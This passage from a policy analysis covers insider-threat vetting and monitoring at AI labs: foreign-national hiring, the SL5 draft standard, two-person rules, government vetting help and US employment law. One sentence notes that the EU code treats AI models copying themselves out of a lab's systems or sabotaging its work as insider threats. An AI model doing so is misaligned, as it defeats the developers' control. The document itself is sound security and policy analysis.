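Katrina Mulligan, a senior member of OpenAI's national security team, had argued in April for the opposite policy. She called foreign hires a "national strategic asset" and wanted an "accelerated pathway to citizenship" for them. Citizenship would have some practical security benefits, even though it wouldn't change anyone's loyalties. Citizens are eligible for a clearance, and so for a real investigation. They don't depend on a visa that a government or an employer can take away. Unlike green card holders, they can also sponsor their parents to immigrate, which moves those parents out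 of a foreign government's reach.

In March 2026, before the arrest, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, wrote in court papers that the department's concerns about Anthropic included its reliance on staff with ties to China. He was defending the decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons.

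"Ties to China" could mean any of the four kinds of tie, and the courts have not had to decide which. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California struck down one version of the label. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she found that the government's only remaining reason specific to Anthropic was a lack of "trust" that came from the company's public criticism. A month later, a divided appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel version. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority relied on the company's limits on military use. Lin's order also records that the Pentagon's own vetting agency had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review, when any serious danger from its staff should have been raised.

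In August 2026 OpenAI agreed to pay $3.2 million to settle Justice Department allegations that it had favored foreign visa holders over American workers, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI to Pay $3.2M After DOJ Says It Favored Foreign Visa Holders* (2026). A lab that switched to hiring only citizens could violate the same body of discrimination law.

### How much talent is at stake

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cited by Just Security, found that roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. A citizens-only rule would exclude a smaller share, because many of these researchers have since become citizens. The labs don't publish how many of their technical staff are currently foreign nationals. Mulligan said only that the number at OpenAI was significant.

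The best-known figures on researchers trained in China come from MacroPolo, a former research group at the Paulson Institute. It tracked researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and treated them as roughly the top fifth of the field. It assigned each researcher to the country where they earned their first degree.

| Top AI researchers (MacroPolo) | 2019 | 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
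| First degree from China | 29% | 47% |
| Work in the United States | 59% | 42% |
| Work in China | 11% | 28% |
| Chinese-trained share of those in the United States | 27% | 38% |

These figures imply that about 55 percent of the Chinese-trained group worked in the United States in 2019 and about a third in 2022. Those working in the United States still made up about 16 percent of all top researchers in both years. The proportion of the group working there fell because China was training many more people, and most of the additional ones stayed in China. Just Security attributes a much higher figure to MacroPolo, that 72 percent of China-educated AI researchers now work at US institutions. That is hard to reconcile with the 2022 data unless it describes a different population.

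Chinese researchers who have already moved to the United States tend to stay. Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang of the Carnegie Endowment found that of 100 leading Chinese researchers working at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Most stayed despite the China Initiative, the pandemic and years of hostile politics, but an outright ban would give those 87 no choice.

The best evidence on fear comes from *Caught in the Crossfire*, which Yu Xie, Xihong Lin and colleagues published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2023. Between December 2021 and March 2022, they surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent with tenured or tenure-track jobs at American universities. Of these, 72 percent did not feel safe as researchers, 61 percent had thought about leaving the country, and 45 percent of those who had won federal grants said they now avoided applying for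 them. Yet 89 percent wanted to contribute to American leadership in science. In a separate analysis of published papers, Xie and colleagues found that the number of Chinese scientists moving from American to Chinese institutions was rising steadily.

People who were afraid had more reason to fill in such a survey, and far more people think about leaving than leave. Better pay and laboratories in China would also have drawn people home without the China Initiative. The answer about grants is stronger evidence, because it describes what scientists said they were already doing. Lab staff who feel under suspicion could respond similarly, by avoiding sensitive projects or not reporting a strange approach from an old classmate.

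### Theft prevented against work lost

Anyone who proposes to exclude foreign nationals has to compare the thefts that this would prevent with the work it would lose. For each person excluded, the policy pays only if

$$d \times (r - r_0) \times L > W$$

Here $r$ is the chance that the excluded person would have stolen something important, $r_0$ is the same chance for whoever takes the job instead, and $L$ is the loss from a theft. Exclusion prevents a share $d$ of those thefts, and a foreign service would have carried out the rest anyway through another employee or over the network. The value of the lost work is $W$, including what a rival gains if the person goes to work there, as Qian did in China.

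In an invented example, the excluded person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stealing, the replacement has a 1 in 5,000 chance, and exclusion stops half of the thefts. If a theft costs $200 million, roughly the price of a training run, the expected saving from exclusion is $80,000. A leading lab can pay a senior researcher that much in a couple of months, so excluding them would not be worthwhile. If a theft costs $20 billion, because the stolen model helps a hostile state build weapons, the expected saving is $8 million, and exclusion is worthwhile for all but the most valuable people.

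Two people can therefore agree on how trustworthy each engineer is and still disagree about the policy, because one thinks a leak could lose the company a product while the other thinks it could lead to defeat in a war.

Nobody knows most of these quantities. No lab or government has published thefts per thousand employees by nationality, so $r$ and $r_0$ are guesses, and for most countries even which one is higher is an assumption. $d$ depends on how a foreign service would respond. Estimates of $L$ start at the price of a training run and have no clear upper limit. Labs could estimate part of $W$ from salaries, but this would miss the researchers who never apply because they have heard how others were treated.

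The formula also compares exclusion with doing nothing, the alternative that makes exclusion look most valuable. A lab could instead keep its researchers and make it hard for any one person to copy the weights, which lowers both $r$ and $r_0$ and shrinks the gap between them. If both risks fall to a tenth of their original values, exclusion in the $20 billion example is worth $800,000 per person instead of $8 million.

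## Vetting and monitoring at AI labs, now and as proposed

AI labs publish far more about their technical security than about how they vet people. Their public documents show that two people must approve access to some models' weights, but not how many applicants a lab turned down last year or why.

### What the labs have published

In a privacy notice for applicants and staff, Anthropic says it may collect more information for "pre-employment vetting" once it has decided to make an offer. It has described its limits on access in more detail. In May 2025 it began applying a stricter security standard, ASL-3, to its most capable model. It said that two people had to authorize access to the model's weights, and that it was limiting how much data could leave the systems that held them.

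That month Anthropic also narrowed the aims of ASL-3. The revised policy no longer promised to stop sophisticated insiders, meaning staff who had, or could request, access to systems that process weights. Those employees are the best placed to steal a model. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, repeats a complaint that Anthropic dropped strong insider protections, along with several other commitments, without openly admitting it. The company did list the change in the policy's revision history. A lab's admission that it can't reliably stop such people is also more useful to a regulator than a false claim that it can.

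OpenAI said in 2024 that more than one person must approve access to sensitive resources on its research systems, including model weights. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework matches dangerous capabilities to levels on RAND's security scale. Levels 3 and above imply some protection against insiders, but the framework doesn't describe how Google vets staff.

xAI made the boldest claim. In a risk framework of August 2025, it said its security was good enough to stop a motivated thief without a state's backing from stealing critical information about its models. In the same month it sued Xuechen Li for allegedly taking its secrets.

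In none of these documents does a lab list the findings that would disqualify an applicant.

### What reporters have added

*OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times investigation published in November 2026. The newspaper reported that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own staff. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building in Menlo Park that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. For each company, the newspaper relied on a person familiar with that company's plans.

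Some of the hires are public. OpenAI's head of corporate security since August 2025, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and its board includes Paul Nakasone, a former director of the NSA. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA. Anthropic told the Financial Times that it has strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. People with these backgrounds know how foreign intelligence services recruit, and few software companies have that knowledge. But they learned security work in agencies that resolve doubts against the employee, an approach a lab may not want to copy for most jobs.

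Restricting entry to a building protects information that limits on access to model weights don't, such as designs on whiteboards and conversations in corridors. It also doesn't require anyone to judge who is trustworthy, since a vice-president can be barred from entering without being suspected of anything.

Anthropic said in its 2026 securities filing that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" (quoted by Constantin) and that it expected this to continue. It also warned investors that foreign states and competitors could pressure staff who had joined honestly.

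In 2024 KnowBe4, a company outside AI that trains office workers to recognize online fraud, hired an impostor as a software engineer after four video interviews and a background check. The check came back clean because he had stolen a real American's identity. KnowBe4 caught him when his new work laptop began loading malicious software, and said he was from North Korea. A deeper check of debts or relatives would only have turned up more about the person whose identity he had stolen. Meeting new hires in person and comparing their faces with their documents works much better, and it treats every applicant the same way.

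Outsiders can't check most of what the labs say about vetting. Labs don't publish how many employees can access the model weights, how often their monitoring raises an alarm, how many alarms turn out to be false, or what happens to the people involved. A lab with careless vetting could issue the same statement as a lab with excellent vetting. The number of false alarms is the most serious omission, because without it outsiders can't tell whether a program finds thieves or mostly harasses honest engineers.

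### What the EU and California ask for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is more specific about insiders than California's law. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

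That chapter calls for background checks on employees and contractors who have or might reasonably obtain access to unreleased weights or the systems that control access to them. A signatory can use a different measure if it achieves the same aim. Under the code, insider threats also include AI models that copy themselves out of a lab's systems or sabotage the lab's work, so some of the recommended protections apply to software as well as people.

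California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased model weights from unauthorized changes or transfers "by internal or external parties". The law doesn't require background checks. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including failure to follow the framework, so companies have a reason to promise as little as possible about vetting.

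The EU code identifies the people a lab should check, and SB 53 requires a lab to explain its practices publicly, but neither specifies what a lab should count against someone. A lab could comply with both whether it rejected people for having relatives abroad or rejected no one.

### Why checks should rise with access

eCFR's *Sensitivity level designations and investigative requirements* requires US agencies to place each national security position in one of three levels, according to the damage its holder could do. The lowest level is for jobs with the potential to cause "significant or serious damage", and the other two are for jobs that could cause worse damage. The level determines how thoroughly the government investigates the person in the job.

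Just Security proposes something similar for foreign staff at AI labs. For most employees, the lab would confirm immigration status and check names against government lists. It would look into the foreign contacts of people who query unreleased models or test them for dangerous knowledge of weapons and hacking. The few who could move raw weights or switch off a model's safeguards would fill in a detailed questionnaire and go through continuous vetting, and the lab would judge them by guidelines adapted from SEAD 4. This tiered approach makes as much sense for American employees.

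Grading checks by access also reduces false alarms. The check that flagged about 200 innocent people among 4,000 staff would flag only about two among the 40 who can reach the weights. The lab can investigate two people properly, and their access gives it a much better reason to ask about their finances.

### The SL5 Standard's five levels

The most detailed public plan for vetting lab staff comes from the Security Level 5 (SL5) Task Force, a nonprofit group that works with security engineers from the labs. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, for labs that want to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. They thank OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief, among others, for contributions, though this doesn't imply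 that either agrees with the draft. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, best practice at the leading labs does not yet reach SL5.

Under the draft, a lab would assign every job one of five sensitivity levels, based on its access to the most sensitive models and to critical security systems. Level 1 is for ordinary corporate access, and Level 5 is for custodians, who handle the model weights. A separate framework document sets the exact boundaries of the levels in between.

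| Sensitivity level | Background check | Monitoring | Duties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | Disclosure form | Periodic criminal checks, audits of accounts | Confidentiality agreement, consent to monitoring |
| 3 | Disclosure form | More than at level 2 | Also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Disclosure form, plus interviews with the employee and references | More than at level 3 | Also give notice of travel and accept that some actions need two people |
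| 5 | As at level 4 | Intensive monitoring of work on the restricted systems | Also follow custodian rules and accept restrictions after leaving |

The lab would recheck people every 18 months at level 1 and every 13 months at level 5, with the other levels in between. It would also recheck anyone who moves to a more sensitive job or whose monitoring turns up something worrying.

Most of the duties fit the evidence about spies quite well, especially the duty to declare foreign contacts and second jobs. The interviews are less convincing because people are bad at spotting liars.

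The background form is the weakest part of the plan. Everyone, including people at level 1, would fill in a "Private SF-86", named after the government questionnaire. A lab has little reason to ask a cook or a recruiter about relatives, debts and drug use, and doing so departs from the draft's own principle that checks should rise with access. Storing thousands of these forms would also give hackers another target, one especially useful to anyone who wants to recruit or blackmail the lab's staff. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had stolen the background records of 21.5 million people from its personnel office.

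The 13 months for a custodian and 18 for somebody with an email account are also strange. If the custodian poses a vastly greater risk, it's hard to see why the lab should check them only five months sooner.

The draft's physical rules also create a practical difficulty. Every place where someone can use the protected network must be inside a secure area called a Red Zone. Only people at level 5 may enter without an escort, and even they may not be there alone. A level 4 researcher who wants to run an experiment at one of those terminals therefore needs a level 5 colleague beside them the whole time. The lab must either have level 5 staff spend much of their time escorting or promote many researchers to level 5, in which case the top level would no longer be small.

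Thiergart and colleagues doubt that even this is enough. A company can use only the records it may lawfully obtain, and they call private vetting "inherently limited". They leave open whether SL5 requires government help through classified contracts, shared information or new laws. They also don't know how to check foreign citizens and staff in overseas offices to an equivalent standard, or how much monitoring is feasible in states with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois.

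*Personnel Screening*, a web version of the same rule, describes two routes. A lab could partner with the government and rely on its investigators and adjudicators, which the SL5 Task Force thinks gives the strongest assurance, or it could use the five levels on its own. The government can find things that a company can't, such as a link to a known intelligence officer. But Aldrich Ames, Robert Hanssen and Ana Montes all spied for years while holding government clearances, which gives some reason to doubt government vetting too.

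### What the government changed after Manning and Snowden

Two leaks by people with clearances pushed the government toward controls that depend less on picking the right people.

Chelsea Manning copied the documents for WikiLeaks onto discs while working as an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq. The Pentagon responded by disabling writing to discs and drives on most computers on its secret network. In October 2011 President Obama signed Executive Order 13587, which required agencies with classified networks to set up insider-risk programs. Under federal guidance that Thiergart and colleagues reprint, a senior official runs each program, and the agency has to assess it. A central team combines computer records with information from personnel and other offices, monitors what individuals do on classified government computers, and trains staff to recognize warning signs.

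Edward Snowden, a contractor who administered computer systems for the NSA, took a large collection of its documents in 2013 and gave them to journalists. His job gave him access to systems that most analysts couldn't reach, and he worked largely unobserved. The NSA's director, Keith Alexander, then announced a two-person rule to prevent system administrators from moving sensitive data alone. The military had long used such a rule for nuclear weapons. Alexander also said he planned to replace about 90 percent of the agency's system administrators with automation, which would reduce the number of people with this access.

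In 2016 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the NSA had not fully implemented the two-person rule it had announced or meaningfully reduced the number of people with special privileges. That August the FBI arrested Harold Martin, another NSA contractor, who had taken home some 50 terabytes of material over about two decades. A lab's published promise of two-person approval therefore deserves caution until an independent party has tested it.

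Continuous vetting spread more slowly but further. According to the *PV Admin Transition Report* (2025), the government had enrolled its whole national security workforce by January 2025 and had begun enrolling "public trust" staff. RAND explains that people in public trust jobs can affect government operations or public confidence. They don't necessarily handle secrets, so these checks now extend well beyond people with access to classified information.

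The case of Jack Teixeira suggests that such checks can miss behavior that supervisors see. Teixeira, a young airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted classified documents in an online chat group until his arrest in April 2023. The Pentagon had by then enrolled its cleared staff in continuous vetting. Police and credit records probably contained nothing new to trigger an alert, but supervisors had seen him taking notes on intelligence he had no need to read and had told him to stop. An Air Force investigation found that some people in his unit had known of his conduct and not fully reported it, and the service disciplined 15 of them. Under the critical-path model, his note-taking counted as a concerning behavior, and his supervisors could check it without guessing at his character.

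### One engineer who can move weights

An engineer at an AI lab might have the job of copying a model's finished weights from the computers that trained it to those that will run it for customers. If the lab has no other controls, it has to trust her completely, because nothing would stop her from stealing the model. It will want to know whether she is in debt, whether she is angry about her last review and whom she calls abroad.

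The lab could instead limit what the engineer can do. The Frontier Model Forum, which the leading labs set up, recommends in *Foundational Security Practices* giving people only the access their duties require. So the engineer would have no standing access to the weights. She would get permission for one transfer at a time, which would expire when the transfer was done, and she could send the files only to approved machines. The forum also recommends that critical tasks require two or more administrators, and that companies divide duties so that no single person or team controls a whole operation. A colleague from another team would therefore have to approve each transfer, and a separate team would keep the log.

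To see how much this helps, suppose 20 engineers have this job and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being willing to steal the weights. Assume also that vetting catches 80 percent of the willing ones, as in the earlier example of a lab with 4,000 staff.

| Controls on the 20 engineers | Chance that someone can steal the weights |
| --- | --- |
| Each can act alone | 2% |
| Each can act alone, after vetting | 0.4% |
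| Two must agree | 0.02% |
| Two must agree, but colleagues approve one request in ten without looking | 0.2% |

The two-person rule lowers the risk more than vetting does, even when colleagues apply it a little lazily. Vetting lowers the risk by 1.6 percentage points if each engineer can act alone, but by less than 0.02 points if two must agree. Either way, it wrongly flags about one of the 20 engineers.

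These figures assume that one engineer being a thief doesn't make it more likely that another is. A foreign service with enough money might recruit two people, and friends may approve each other's requests out of politeness. Federal guidance recommends rotating the pairs to make collusion harder. Thiergart and colleagues want dual authorization largely because they don't trust private vetting to catch skilled spies, and they require at least one level 5 custodian to take part in any operation on the weights.

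Limiting the speed of the connection adds protection that doesn't depend on judging people. The SL5 draft would physically cap how fast data can leave the rooms that hold the weights, although the speed is still undecided. At one megabit per second, two terabytes would take about 185 days to get out. Larger legitimate transfers would use encrypted physical media, so moving a model would have to be planned and witnessed.

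The engineer's employer still needs to confirm her identity, ask about outside work and foreign contacts, and close her accounts when she leaves. It has much less reason to ask whether she might give in to pressure, because she would also have to persuade a colleague to go along with her.

This works far better for weights than for ideas, which, as RAND notes in a later report, are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's expertise. The plain text of all the documents Ding took would pass through that one-megabit connection in under six minutes. A lab can keep a researcher from reading about projects she isn't working on, but it can't require a second person's approval before she shares what she remembers, so it still has to make some judgment about the people who know the most valuable methods.

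### NSPM-11 and the government's offer to help

On June 5, 2026, a week before the Commerce Department cut off Anthropic's foreign staff, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI and national security. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to form partnerships with "willing" companies to secure the most advanced AI. The agencies could help by "assisting with personnel vetting", sharing intelligence on threats and testing defenses with the companies. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* stresses that companies don't have to take part.

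The agencies had 120 days, until October 3. The memorandum doesn't require them to publicly disclose anything about the partnerships, so employees may not find out whether their lab has accepted help with vetting, let alone whether the government has looked into them. It also doesn't specify which employees the agencies would check or what criteria they would use.

Just Security suggests that the government could help by searching its own files, keeping anything sensitive to itself, and sending the lab a recommendation about the employee's access. This would fill the largest gap in private vetting. It would also get around a California rule (covered with the other employment laws) that lets employees see some reports about themselves.

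Withholding the evidence would hurt the employee, who couldn't point out if it concerned someone else with the same name. The lab couldn't evaluate the recommendation either, and few companies would ignore a government warning about a person who can access their model weights. Contractors generally didn't ignore it when the government denied their staff clearances during the Lavender Scare. NSPM-11 contains the usual clause that it creates no rights enforceable in court, so any route of appeal would have to come from somewhere else. At the least, the government could tell the lab what kind of concern it has and how confident it is, and let a separate official hear the employee's side.

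Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a larger, national effort to develop SL5 protections against theft, malicious changes and sabotage, with personnel security as one part. Public money would make sense for the parts that every lab needs but can't build alone.

### Clearances for AI work on cryptography

The government may soon go beyond offers of help. On December 6, 2026, Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people, that the NSA was considering a rule that people in the AI industry must hold US security clearances to do sensitive work on cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). The NSA was also considering limits on what commercial users could do and a requirement that it see significant findings first.

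Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have already paused much of this work at the NSA's request, according to the same sources, Anthropic since October and Google since November. *NSA weighs security clearances for AI cryptography work, Reuters reports* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the labs had told the agency they could plausibly break encryption. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become formal rules or who would enforce them.

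The case for clearances is stronger for codebreaking than for most AI work. A method for breaking a widely used code might fit on a few pages, so limits on bandwidth wouldn't contain it. The damage could be enormous, and only a few people need to be involved. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make the decisions in this area, including "who sees what when".

A clearance rule would exclude most non-citizens, since the government rarely gives them access to secrets. One of Reuters' sources said the government could classify some foreign cryptographers' own work and then forbid them to read it. That would treat them as risks for knowing something they had discovered. US law has long treated nuclear weapon designs in a similar way, as secret from the moment anyone works them out, but building a nuclear weapon also requires uranium or plutonium, while code-breaking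 requires only computers.

Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research anyway: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that large companies and independent experts think such controls would harm national security. The timing strengthens their argument. A source told Reuters that the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. A Top Secret clearance can easily take longer than 90 days. If those estimates are right, the United States could lose its whole lead while researchers waited for clearances to start work.

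Requiring labs to report findings to the government before publishing them would exclude nobody, so it seems easier to defend than requiring clearances. The NSA is an awkward recipient, though, because it breaks codes as well as protecting them, and it may want to keep quiet about a weakness that the public needs fixed.

### Surveillance, dissent and slower research

Monitoring is least intrusive when it tracks access to the protected files. A log of who opened or moved the weights contains little about anyone's private life. Federal insider-risk programs also combine such logs with personnel records. According to the guidance that Thiergart and colleagues reprint, there is "compelling evidence" that disgruntled behavior and quarrels with coworkers often precede some kinds of insider crime, but using these records raises privacy concerns. The evidence about disgruntlement is weaker for a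 company worried about theft, because few of the insiders in Carnegie Mellon's collection seemed disgruntled.

Just Security recommends that labs log employees' prompts to internal models and the models' responses, in case a response contains controlled information. This is a good reason to keep logs for unreleased models that could help someone build a weapon. But engineers may use the same models for nearly everything, so the logs could also capture something like a draft complaint about a manager. A lab could reduce this problem by logging everything, letting investigators read only the entries flagged by a specific alarm, and recording each time they do so.

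Dissent is a harder problem, because an insider-risk team answers to the same executives whom an employee may want to criticize. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. He says the alleged leak was a harmless safety document he had shared with outside researchers for comments, and that he had earlier angered managers by sending the board a memo about weak protection against foreign spies. OpenAI says his complaints to the board did not lead to his dismissal. If his account is right, OpenAI used its secrecy rules against someone who was asking for better security. Even if OpenAI's account is right, an ordinary dismissal for a leak can easily look like retaliation, which is nearly as bad for colleagues deciding whether to speak up.

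The government's programs grew out of leaks to WikiLeaks and journalists, and they make little distinction between a whistleblower and a spy. Labs don't have to treat the two alike. SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks and requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for such reports. A lab could deny its insider-risk team access to that channel and have someone outside the management chain review any investigation of anyone who has used it. These steps would weaken security very little, since a report to a regulator doesn't give anyone the model weights.

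Tighter controls also slow research, some kinds more than others. Under the SL5 draft, nobody could write and run code interactively on the machines that hold the weights, and the lab would have to test and sign every program beforehand. This would work for an engineer who moves finished models a few times a month, but it would be much worse for researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who examine a model's internal workings, partly to find out whether it is safe, and who learn by trying one small thing after another. The SL5 draft acknowledges that its limits on moving data may also make it infeasible to train a model across several distant sites.

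Some of this burden may ease as AI systems do more of the research. The draft lets models write and run experiments in confined areas outside the rooms that hold the model weights, without a full human review of each program, so human researchers could wait less than the rules suggest. A lab can also control access to the weights strictly while keeping the rest of its work fairly open. For a researcher who never needs the raw files, working through an interface is a minor inconvenience, and it gives her employer a reason not to investigate her private life.

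## What the law allows and how a decision can be challenged

Most American employees work "at will", so a company can reject or dismiss them without giving a reason, unless its real reason is one the law forbids. A lab therefore needs no specific statute to reject an applicant who lied about a second job. The law matters when the lab wants to act on someone's origins, private life or health, or to use certain methods to investigate them.

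### Origin, sex and sexual orientation

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers with 15 or more staff from discriminating by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. A lab that rejected an engineer from Ohio because her great-grandparents were Chinese would break this law.

Title VII's list of protected traits does not include citizenship. In *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing* (1973), the Supreme Court let a Texas clothing maker refuse to hire a Mexican citizen under a rule that it employed only U.S. citizens. Nearly all the workers at that plant were of Mexican descent, so the company clearly wasn't using the rule as a cover for keeping Mexicans out. A lab that hired Canadian and French citizens but no Chinese ones would find it much harder to argue that it was selecting by citizenship and not by national origin.

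A rule against people with close family in China doesn't mention national origin, but it would fall mostly on people of Chinese origin. Title VII requires an employer to show that a rule with such a lopsided effect is related to the job and necessary for the business. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give cases based on unequal effect low priority, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, then stopped pursuing them. Congress has not changed the statute, so employees can still sue with their own lawyers.

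Title VII also has a national-security exception. It lets an employer reject or dismiss someone who fails to meet a security requirement, but only if the requirement comes from a program under a federal statute or executive order. The exception covers a defense contractor that dismisses an engineer because the Pentagon denied her a clearance, but not a lab that applies its own version of SEAD 4. Help with vetting under NSPM-11 probably doesn't change this, since the partnerships are voluntary and a recommendation isn't a requirement, though no court seems to have decided the point.

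Title VII has clearly covered sexual orientation nationwide only since 2020, when the Supreme Court decided *Bostock v. Clayton County*. The Georgia county had fired Gerald Bostock, who worked on child welfare, after he joined a gay softball league. The Court reasoned that an employer who fires a man for being attracted to men, but would keep a woman who is attracted to men, treats the two differently because of sex. It applied similar reasoning to transgender employees. The blackmail argument is no defense for a private employer under Title VII, although that kind of rational reason was enough for the Pentagon in *High Tech Gays*.

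In January 2025 Trump told the attorney general to correct what he called a misapplication of *Bostock*, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has since withdrawn much of its support for transgender workers. Only Congress or the Supreme Court can undo the ruling. California's discrimination law also explicitly covers sexual orientation and gender identity.

Title VII also protects members of majority groups. In June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman who said an Ohio agency had favored gay colleagues, and held that she did not have to meet a higher standard of proof. An American-born engineer who believes a lab rejected him because of his national origin can sue on the same terms as an immigrant.

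### Citizenship and export rules

A separate immigration statute, 8 U.S.C. 1324b, bars employers with four or more staff from rejecting or dismissing citizens, permanent residents, refugees or asylees because of their citizenship status. Permanent residents lose this protection if they don't apply for naturalization within six months of becoming eligible. An employer may prefer a citizen to an equally qualified noncitizen. It may also insist on citizenship where a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. An order like the June 2026 letter to Anthropic could count as such a requirement while it was in force.

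Abdulrahman Alfozan had a green card. If OpenAI had turned him down in 2025 for not being a citizen, it would probably have broken this law, and his later arrest would not have been a defense.

Section 1324b does not cover engineers on work visas, but Section 1981 may. That law, a civil rights statute from Reconstruction, gives everyone in the country the same right to make contracts as white citizens, and courts have applied it to discrimination against noncitizens. In *Rajaram v. Meta Platforms* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers California held that it also protects citizens. Rajaram, a naturalized American, had accused Meta of preferring visa holders because it could pay them less. A San Francisco lab that excluded every visa holder could therefore face a claim under Section 1981, even though 1324b allows the policy.

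The rules on deemed exports don't restrict permanent residents, refugees or asylees, according to a Justice Department fact sheet of April 2023. Companies sometimes cite export rules as their reason for hiring only citizens, but the rules give them no reason to reject these applicants. An employer may ask about someone's citizenship or immigration status to find out whether it needs an export license, but the department advises keeping that question separate from the check that a new hire is allowed to work.

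According to the Justice Department, General Motors combined its export-compliance checks with its work-authorization checks and made permanent residents show an unexpired foreign passport before they could start work. Neither export law nor immigration law required this. In 2023 GM agreed to pay a $365,000 penalty.

In August 2023 the department brought a larger case against SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, alleging that it had turned away refugees and asylees by claiming that export law required it. The department dropped the case in February 2025, a month after Trump returned to office. It has since concentrated on employers accused of favoring visa holders over Americans, as in its settlement with OpenAI. But an applicant can bring a 1324b complaint without the department's support, so a lab would be unwise to treat the change in enforcement as permission to turn refugees and asylees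 away.

### Politics, treatment, debts and foreign pay

Title VII doesn't protect political beliefs, and it still contains a clause letting employers act against members of the American Communist Party. California's Labor Code, by contrast, forbids employers to control their employees' political activities, so a San Francisco lab that dismissed an engineer for marching against military AI would have a weak legal defense.

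The "Private SF-86" in the SL5 draft would conflict with several laws if a lab copied the government's questions. The Americans with Disabilities Act bars employers from asking about psychiatric treatment before making a job offer. After the offer, an employer may ask if it asks everyone entering the same kind of job. It can't ask current staff every 13 months without a job-related reason.

California lets employers use credit reports only for certain jobs, but these include jobs with access to trade secrets, which would cover most research staff. Most employers in the state must also make a conditional offer before checking criminal records. They must then consider how serious the offense was, how long ago it happened and what the job involves, which is similar to the whole-person rule.

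Asking about money from a foreign government is legally much safer, provided the lab asks everyone. A company can already dismiss an at-will employee for hiding a second salary, even if the employee committed no crime. In *Written Testimony* to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Lyons (2026), a former CIA officer who now helps companies counter economic espionage, correctly says that joining a Chinese talent program is usually not a crime. He is wrong that this leaves companies without "the hook needed to terminate employment" when they discover an employee in one.

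He proposes that the government publish a list of organizations that conduct economic espionage and make it a crime to knowingly take money from one. Scientists would then know in advance which contracts to avoid, which many of the professors in the China Initiative did not, and the offense would be based on a payment instead of a person's origins. Much would depend on how officials compiled the list.

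### Polygraphs and background reports

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from requiring, requesting or suggesting a lie-detector test. The ban also covers voice-stress analyzers and similar devices, so it may well apply to software that supposedly detects lies in a recorded interview.

A private employer may ask an employee to take a polygraph while investigating a specific loss, such as a theft. The employee must have had access to what was taken, and the employer must have reasonable grounds for suspicion and state them in writing. Even then, the employer can't dismiss someone for failing or refusing the test without other evidence. Because the exception limits testing to people already under suspicion, a failed test is less likely to be a false alarm than it would be in general screening.

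The Fair Credit Reporting Act governs reports that an employer buys from a screening firm, whether or not they mention credit. The employer has to tell the applicant in a separate document that it may get a report, obtain written permission, and provide a copy of the report before rejecting anyone because of it. The employer can skip these steps when an outside investigator is looking into suspected misconduct, but if it acts on the findings, it must then give the employee a summary of them.

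California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) adds requirements for reports on a person's character, reputation and way of life. According to Just Security, the employer has to disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, and the applicant can request a copy of the report. An employer that violates the act can owe each applicant $10,000, or the actual damages if those are higher.

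Lyons argues that this effectively prevents companies from checking for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared" with a candidate. He wants Congress to override the act. His worry is reasonable, because a planted applicant who reads the report learns which parts of the cover story held up, and the intelligence service behind that applicant can fix the rest before sending someone else.

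The act complicates these checks but still allows them. A screening firm can generally withhold the names of the people it interviewed unless the applicant sues. The notice requirements don't apply when the employer already suspects wrongdoing. The lab's own staff can also interview references without producing a report covered by the act, although they may have to hand over any public records they collect.

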